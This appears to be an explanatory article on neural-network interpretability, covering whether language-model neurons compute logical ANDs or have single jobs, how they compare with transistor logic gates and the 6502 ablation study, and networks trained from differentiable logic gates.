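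A layer can compute useful ANDs without being trained. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern appeared, and the learned two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. A successful probe for A AND B is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to compute it.

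Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks found so many apparently useless XORs in language models. But Marks's XOR probe failed on a version of Llama-2-13B with shuffled weights, so random weights alone do not seem to explain the XORs in that model.

### Do neurons in language models have single jobs?

If language models relied heavily on the universal-AND construction, many of their neurons should respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. In the small example, the neuron ABCD is active for six different pairs and helps to read out all six. Interpretability researchers long believed that neurons in language models behaved this way, but several studies from late 2026 suggest that most do not.

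In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main job. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they start by detecting one concept and then extend to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". In an early image model, a well-known neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

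The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations an auditor includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. One auditor who sees how "iy" led to "do it yourself" may count one job where another would count two. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which random directions in a model's internal space seemed about as coherent as real neurons, judging by the texts that activated them most. The share of random directions that pass the same audit would be a useful baseline.

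Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They find that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, and they show how a neuron can respond to unrelated texts but still have a consistent effect. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John".

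This is evidence against the simplest version of the universal-AND construction, in which a neuron contributes to many unrelated ANDs whenever it is active. It is weaker evidence against a dense circuit like the one Newgas found, because a tiny contribution to each of thousands of outputs might not show up as a concept. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a neuron can have an interpretable role that it shares with others.

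Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected expert groups raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The loss should have risen more if the model depended mainly on averages over many weakly active neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated roles.

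The result may not be typical of other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study did not measure whether each neuron has a single job, and inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of the 90% claim.

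Other researchers are more sceptical about how far readable neurons help. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as serving several functions. They add that readable parts are not enough, because superposition can create strong connections between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

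A neuron that does only one thing can still compute an AND, as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example does. A model full of such neurons would be close to the obvious solution of one neuron per AND. That solution seems to require the most neurons for logical words, because "not" can apply to any concept, and separate neurons for "not gas", "not in Asia" and every other combination would soon fill a layer. A language model would be using something like the universal-AND construction to process "not" if the same neurons were active for many unrelated negated concepts and only their combined activity identified which concept was negated.

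## Comparison with the wiring of logic gates in computers

Every logic gate in a computer chip has its own transistors and always computes the same operator, so engineers never have to separate several functions within one gate. They can explain a chip completely, from individual transistors up to arithmetic. Researchers cannot yet do this for a language model, partly because of how it differs from a chip.

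### From transistors to addition

A transistor is a switch that responds to a voltage. In most chips a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. An n-type transistor conducts when its control voltage is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is low. A NAND gate, which computes NOT (x AND y), needs two of each:

- Two n-type transistors, one after the other, link the output to ground. Current passes only if both conduct, so they pull the output down to 0 when x and y are both 1.
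- Two p-type transistors, side by side, link the output to the power supply. Either one is enough, so they pull the output up to 1 when x or y is 0.

The path to ground conducts when x AND y is true, and the path to the supply conducts when (NOT x) OR (NOT y) is true. By De Morgan's laws, exactly one of these conditions holds for any pair of inputs. The output therefore always has a definite value, and the supply never connects directly to ground.

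NAND gates alone can produce the three familiar operators:

| Operator | Built from NAND |
| --- | --- |
| NOT x | x NAND x |
| x AND y | (x NAND y) NAND (x NAND y) |
| x OR y | (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y) |

AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to implement any truth table. An engineer writes an AND for each row whose output is 1, negating the inputs that are 0 in that row, and joins the ANDs with OR. For XOR this gives (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y). If no row has the output 1, the engineer can use x AND NOT x, which is always 0. AND and OR without NOT are not enough, because any circuit of AND and OR gates outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1. In 1913 Henry Sheffer published a proof that NAND alone is enough.

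Arithmetic needs little more. A half adder adds two binary digits:

| x | y | Carry (x AND y) | Sum (x XOR y) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Five NAND gates, or 20 transistors, can form a half adder, which adds two bits, x and y, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. If n is x NAND y, the carry is n NAND n, and the sum is (x NAND n) NAND (y NAND n). Two half adders and an OR gate make a full adder, which also adds the carry from the previous column. A chain of full adders can add numbers of any length.

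XOR also works as a NOT that another signal switches on and off, since x XOR 0 is x and x XOR 1 is NOT x. A language model needs the same operation to judge sentences that may or may not contain "not".

### Clean voltages and the clock

Real voltages are never exact, so chips leave a margin for error. In TTL, a standard that many early chips followed, a gate has to output less than 0.4 volts for a 0 and more than 2.4 volts for a 1, but its inputs accept anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. If interference raises a 0 from 0.4 to 0.7 volts, the next gate still reads it as a 0 and produces a clean output. Without this restoration, errors of 0.05 volts at each of a hundred stages could add up to 5 volts.

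Gates also take time to respond. Suppose both inputs of the half adder change from 0 to 1. The sum should stay at 0, but n takes a moment to fall from 1 to 0. Until it does, the next two gates combine the new inputs with the old n, and the sum briefly becomes 1. A clock keeps such false values from spreading. Registers, which store bits between steps, copy their inputs only when the clock ticks, and designers leave enough time between ticks for the gates to settle.

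### Neurons as gates, running on gates

The comparison between neurons and logic gates goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Their model neuron either fires or stays silent at each time step. It fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. Lowering the threshold turns AND into OR, as changing the bias does in an artificial neuron, and adding an inhibitory input to a neuron that would otherwise fire gives NOT. In 1945, John von Neumann drew on their notation to describe the logic of EDVAC, an early stored-program computer.

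Language models also run on chips made of logic gates. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, wrote out the logic for multiplying two of the 8-bit numbers their models use. It has 240 AND terms containing 1,222 literals and gave the exact product for all 64,516 pairs of finite values. But a multiplier works the same way whether its inputs come from the vector for "not" or the vector for "frog", so its truth table doesn't show how the model handles negation.

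The two kinds of logic can be stacked. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes earlier projects that compiled a processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, so that the model could run a tiny story-writing language model as an ordinary program. Each character of the story took about 25,000 of the larger model's tokens. The physical chip, the simulated processor and the story model each need their own explanation.

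A fair comparison between chips and models therefore concerns the algorithms by which a design made of gates and a trained network arrive at their results. The chip's algorithm works with two levels, while the model's works with graded values. This difference does not apply to the hardware, because every number in a model is a string of bits.

### Where a model's circuits differ from a chip's

A wire always joins the same two gates, whereas an attention head selects its source by content, so it can read from the third word of one prompt and the thirtieth word of another. Computers can also select by content, but they need extra gates. A multiplexer passes on x when a control signal s is 1 and y when s is 0, by computing (s AND x) OR ((NOT s) AND y). Memory does this on a larger scale, using the bits of an address to select which stored value to read. An attention head is therefore more like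 a memory lookup than a wire, although it can blend several sources. Li and colleagues replaced this blending with a yes/no selection. They sorted each head's queries and keys into a few types, looked up whole-number scores in small tables, and kept every token that scored close to the highest.

Many programs use the same adder, but its gates perform only one addition at a time, whereas neurons in superposition contribute to several computations at once. This difference is smaller if most neurons in language models have one main function, as Cammarata argues.

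The lack of restoration may matter more. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND exactly. But if both inputs are 0.8, the output is 0.6. Two outputs of 0.6 give 0.2 in the next layer, and two of 0.2 give 0 in the layer after that. A logic gate would have restored the nearly true value to 1 at the first step. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds networks that match their gates exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, but it does not claim that the values in between have a Boolean meaning. It also warns that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy the exact match.

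Transformers can restore signals if their design or training encourages it. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), tiny transformers evaluate Boolean formulas by simplifying them step by step. After each step, a normalisation turns every token's vector back into a clean symbol, with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Chawla and Dhiman get exact logic from a pair of ReLU units. For a whole number z and a whole-number threshold θ,

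ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

is 1 if z is at least θ and 0 otherwise. The transformer architecture therefore allows exact logic, and the approximations in ordinary models come from what training rewards.

Training also explains the difference in reliability. Engineers specify a gate's truth table in advance and can test every row. No one specified how Llama-3.1 should process "not", and it learned both a mechanism that favours the right answer and a shortcut that favours the un-negated one. A chip built from exact gates can still give wrong answers if its design is faulty. Intel's Pentium processor of the early 1990s got some divisions wrong because a lookup table lacked several entries.

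Engineers also design redundancy into chips. A spacecraft computer may run three copies of a circuit all the time and take a majority vote, so that one failure does no harm. By contrast, nobody planned the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, and they contribute more when the main heads stop working.

### Removing transistors from a simulated processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how a simple chip works, using the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Another team had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope images, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

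| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, but those transistors belong to adders and other general parts that any game can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains, for example, Donkey Kong transistors. The half adder suggests how disabling a general part could stop only one game. Without its carry gate, it goes wrong only when both inputs are 1, so a game that never adds two 1s while starting would run normally, while another game might crash.

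The experiment showed which transistors each game needed, but not that a group of them formed an adder or what an adder computes. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

Recording transistor activity was no more reliable. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the examples that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Linear probes on language models can likewise detect activity that correlates with a property but has no direct role in producing it.

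### What this means for ablation in language models

Ablating an attention head and counting wrong answers is much like removing a transistor and checking whether a game starts. Both methods find parts that the task needs, whether or not those parts carry out the logical operation being studied. Patching activations between prompts that differ only in having "not" or "indeed" comes closer to isolating the operation, as Jonas and Kording wanted.

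Patching can also show what a signal means. Suppose an experimenter copies the carry signal from a half adder adding 1 and 1 into another adding 1 and 0. The second half adder's output changes from 01 to 11 in binary, or from 1 to 3, which shows that a carry of 1 adds 2 to the result. Holding the second half adder's carry at 0 would have changed nothing, because it was already 0.

The same example shows why the choice of inputs matters. An experimenter who only added 1 and 0 could conclude that the carry gate had no function. The operator-swap test on Gemma-2-27B has a similar limitation, because its prompts cover only half of the truth table.

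If disabling part of a language model has no effect on its output, that part may still normally contribute, because a backup may have taken over. This is less likely in a processor with few spare parts.

The unit of analysis may matter most. Even a perfect list of essential transistors would not explain addition, because transistors add only as a group. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers could find an adder if they understood binary code and could control the inputs and outputs of one region of the chip. Palumbo and colleagues did something similar when they proposed and tested an account of each stage of their 2-SAT network. Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. The layers that Chawla and Dhiman compiled could be used this way for language models, since what each neuron does is known.

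### Networks made of gates from the start

Researchers can also train a network made of logic gates, rather than look for gates in a trained network. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this. The main obstacle is that training works by making many small adjustments, and a gate cannot become slightly more like OR. During training, each node therefore computes a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates, and training adjusts the weights. The gates are rewritten to accept any value from 0 to 1, so AND becomes xy and OR becomes x + y − xy. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight, a step that *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) also uses.

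Training determines which logic gate each node uses. In the original design, however, the wiring between nodes is random and stays fixed, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) explains. In a later version by Yue and Jha, training also determines the connections.

The main attraction of these networks is speed. Petersen and colleagues' networks could classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. Such networks are much harder to train than to run. For example, a node whose mixture is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 for inputs of 1 and 0 during training, but 0 once it has become a plain AND gate, so later nodes receive values unlike those they received in training. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2026) list such errors among the obstacles to larger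 networks, along with weak training signals and the heavy computation that training requires. They trace these problems to the way each node represents its choice of gate and propose a more compact representation.

### Gate networks for language

In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained a gate network to translate from English to German. The network has about 1.5 million gates and a table that assigns each word 1,024 values, which become bits after training. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on its overlap with a human translation.

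| Model | BLEU | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | 5.98 | 35.3 |
| GRU (an improved recurrent network) | 5.41 | 34.2 |
| Gate network, with mixtures | 5.00 | 30.9 |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.59 | 29.6 |
| Gate network, with plain gates | 4.39 | 27.7 |

The gate network scored higher than the simple recurrent network only while its nodes were still mixtures. All five scores are very low, so the result shows only that gates can learn something about translation.

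Other projects use gates for part of a model. In *Compact, Fast, and Low-Energy Language Modeling with Differentiable Logic Network Transformers* (2025), Warren replaced the feed-forward (MLP) layers of a pretrained transformer with logic networks and reported similar scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), Oskin built graded versions of logical operators into a language model's feed-forward layers. Oskin reports that training became unstable when a feed-forward layer was entirely Boolean, so the model also keeps ordinary neurons.

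Developers have also tried to build whole language models from AND and NOT gates, which can be combined to express OR by De Morgan's laws. In an online discussion, one developer described such a model, a fairly small recurrent network that read text byte by byte. The developer was still building tools to simplify and analyse its gates, and gave no measure of how well it predicted text. An earlier post, *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* (2022), argued for recurrent networks with few connections and weights of only −1, 0 or 1, but warned that it might overstate the case.

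Chawla and Dhiman tested a related design, a story generator made of 6,400 neurons that output only 0 or 1, much like those of McCulloch and Pitts. It predicts one character at a time by comparing the scores of all 2,016 pairs of candidates and using an AND with 63 inputs to find the candidate that beats all the others. They compiled the generator into 40 layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B, and in their tests the compiled version produced exactly the same characters as the original.

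This precision made the generator worse at prediction. On stories it had not seen, its loss was 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for the small conventional model that the earlier projects had run. The generator thus gave the correct character a typical probability of about 45%, compared with 54% for the conventional model, although the generator has about 20 times as many weights.

### Has gate form made networks easier to understand?

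Very small networks built from logic gates can be easy to understand. On the forum LessWrong, Biddulph argued that gate networks could be much easier to interpret than ordinary neural networks, and pointed to one that had learned to draw a checkerboard with only six gates. A person can follow every step of it and see that one of the gates is redundant. Another participant objected that networks with millions of gates would be no easier to understand than ordinary ones, since researchers would have to look for larger structures in either case.

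The experiment on the 6502 supports this objection. Jonas and Kording knew every transistor and connection, but their methods still did not reveal how the processor worked. The translation network has hundreds of times as many gates as the 6502 has transistors. Engineers can also understand a chip because they build it from standard, named parts such as adders, and the network's random wiring provides no such parts. An on/off neuron can also be complex, since a single neuron in the later layers of Chawla and Dhiman's generator can have up to 500 inputs.

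Expressing a model as logic gates helps more when the gates work on concepts that people can name. Li and colleagues converted two trained models into rules made of AND, OR and NOT, together with small counters, adders and comparators. They had trained one of these models, DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, to identify the emotion in a tweet. For "So exhausted I could cry", 61 of the circuit's conditions were met, and the strongest support for sadness came from "exhausted" and "cry". The circuit puts "exhausted" in the same group as "alone" and "feeling".

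That explanation is exact for the circuit but not for DistilGPT2, because the two agreed on only 71% of test tweets. The circuit was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for DistilGPT2 and 64.0% for a model that only counted words. A version that also used logical rules to choose what each attention head reads was right 56.4% of the time. The more accurate circuit contains about 228,000 literals, and Li and colleagues did not test whether people could use it to predict new answers. They left text-generating models to future work.

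With such a circuit, a researcher could list every rule that depends on a logical word such as "not" without running an experiment. However, the circuit sorts roughly 50,000 word pieces into 256 groups, or about 200 per group, so a rule that mentions the group containing "not" may owe its effect to other words in that group.
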